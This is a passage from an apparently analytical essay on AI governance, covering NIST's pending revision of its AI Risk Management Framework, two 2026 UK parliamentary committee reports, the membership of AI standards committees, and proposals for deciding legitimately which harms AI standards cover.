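The same Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion", and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The instruction appears under a heading about protecting free speech and American values, so the reason given for the change was political. NIST had earlier left some risks out of its generative AI profile, but it did so because there was too little evidence for them.

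More than a year later, NIST had not published the revised text. It listed the revision among its upcoming work in March 2026, and in June its *AI Risk Management Framework* page still described version 1.0 as under revision. By August, the online edition of *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) carried a notice of the instruction above the original text, which still treated fairness, with harmful bias managed, as a feature of trustworthy AI. NIST has meanwhile begun new work based on the framework, including a profile for critical infrastructure operators, for which it released a concept note in April 2026.

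The effect on the list of risks will depend on how NIST carries out the instruction. NIST could remove a sentence about the diversity of a company's staff without changing the duty to look for biased output, but removing every mention of unequal treatment would affect that duty. The instruction mentions only the main framework, but NIST's generative AI profile is based on that framework and covers information integrity and environmental impacts. It would be odd to keep those subjects in the profile after removing them from the framework.

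A company that built its procedures on version 1.0 now has to decide whether to wait. The framework is voluntary, so the company can keep testing for misinformation, but a buyer or regulator who asks whether it "follows NIST" may soon have a different list in mind.

In September 2026, President Trump directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). By the end of that month, NIST had retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence*, though the page still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework". International standards use the older term, and AI developers usually reserve the new one for systems that surpass people. A standard depends on everyone meaning the same thing by its terms, so drafters who refer to US guidance will have to define their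 terms with unusual care.

### Two parliamentary committees and their priorities

Two committees of the British Parliament examined AI in the autumn of 2026 and emphasised different harms. The Joint Committee on Human Rights reported in September on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy. Its examples included sexual deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It found existing law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to coordinate them. It also thought the government had done more about national security than about these harms.

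*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concentrated on frontier models. The committee identified ten gaps in British rules. The first was that nobody had defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Others included the lack of legal powers to examine models, make companies report incidents or halt a release. The committee noted that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

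The committee was right to put the definition of acceptable harm first, because several of the other powers depend on it. An official who can stop a release needs a rule for when to do so, and an auditor who verifies a company's safety claims needs to know what level of safety is enough. Without a definition, the company's own thresholds are likely to become the standard by default.

The committee proposed five approaches that would work together to address different harms: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. Targeted rules might be the main protection against AI systems that help people make pathogens, while someone denied a loan by a biased system could rely on digital rights. The duty to prevent harm could cover hazards that nobody had thought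 to list.

This resembles the middle position, which uses different tools for different risks. It has the same weakness, since Parliament could pass the targeted rules and never enact the digital rights. The committee asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together, which would at least make such an omission visible.

The committee said that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with advice from researchers and industry. This directly challenges company safety frameworks and any standards body that sets limits on its own.

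### Who sits on standards committees

National standards bodies send experts to the international and European committees that write formal standards. These experts are not chosen to represent the public, and most people with the right expertise and an employer willing to pay for their time work in industry. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, identified 143 members of JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards. It found that 55 percent of them worked for companies or consultancies and about 9 percent came from civil society.

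A headcount is only a rough measure of influence. Consultants have many kinds of client, a persuasive academic may sway a committee more than several silent employees, and national bodies cast the formal votes. Committees also need people who know how companies build and test models. But a committee with this membership is more likely to notice an impractical test than a harm left off the list. For example, someone wrongly flagged for benefit fraud by software has no obvious way to join the committee.

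The Ada Lovelace Institute describes further barriers. Standards bodies charge membership fees, usually keep their drafts private, and sell finished standards that can cost hundreds of pounds. The EU has reduced some of these barriers. It funds organisations that represent consumers, workers and other groups in standards work, though they have no vote on the final text. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case that included toy standards that the public interest required access to harmonised standards. The ruling makes it easier for people to read finished standards, but by then it is too late to influence which harms the drafters considered.

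Poorer countries have a similar problem. The institute points out that richer countries led the development of international food safety standards, while poorer exporters struggled more with the cost of meeting them. A broad AI standard could cause the same problem if it required tests only in English and a few European languages. Developers elsewhere would pay for the tests, but users who speak Swahili or Bengali would get little protection from them.

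### What would make the choice legitimate

One solution is to let elected politicians choose which harms the standards cover and what level of each is tolerable, while technical committees design the tests. Each decision then goes to the people with a better claim to make it. For example, a parliament could set the maximum share of conversations in which a chatbot for teenagers may give unsafe replies about suicide, and a committee of clinicians and engineers could work out how to measure that share.

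The division is less clear in practice. The clinicians would have to decide which replies are unsafe, whether to test conversations lasting weeks, and how many test users should be in severe distress. Each choice could make the same legal limit strict or lenient. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that even deciding how thoroughly to test a system involves judging which situations matter. The committee should therefore publish these choices with its reasons, and people outside the industry should have a say in them.

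Control by politicians does not guarantee a good list either. Elected governments made the changes to the British and US institutes and gave NIST its instruction. Voters who disagree can vote for someone else, a power they lack over a company's framework. But a list that changes with every government is hard to build on, because tests and records take years to accumulate. A minority that suffers most from a particular harm may also have too few votes to keep that harm on the list.

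A better procedure would make changes slower and easier to challenge without making them impossible. The public authority could publish the evidence for adding or removing a risk, invite comments and explain its decision. It could also keep collecting data on a risk for several years after removing its limit. The US government could still drop misinformation on free speech grounds, but it would have to state what protection people would lose and who else would provide it. Public money for consumer groups, patients and smaller countries would make participation depend less on who can afford it, as would Nguyen and colleagues' proposal to reserve seats for public-interest groups.

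Courts also limit how much depends on the list. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares AI standards with those in medicine, where a doctor who followed the standard may still be liable for an injury, and a court can hear experts on what reasonable care required. If courts treat AI standards the same way, a person harmed by a risk the drafters left out could still bring a claim. Legislators would weaken that protection if they gave companies immunity for following a standard, and a shorter list would then leave more harms without a remedy.
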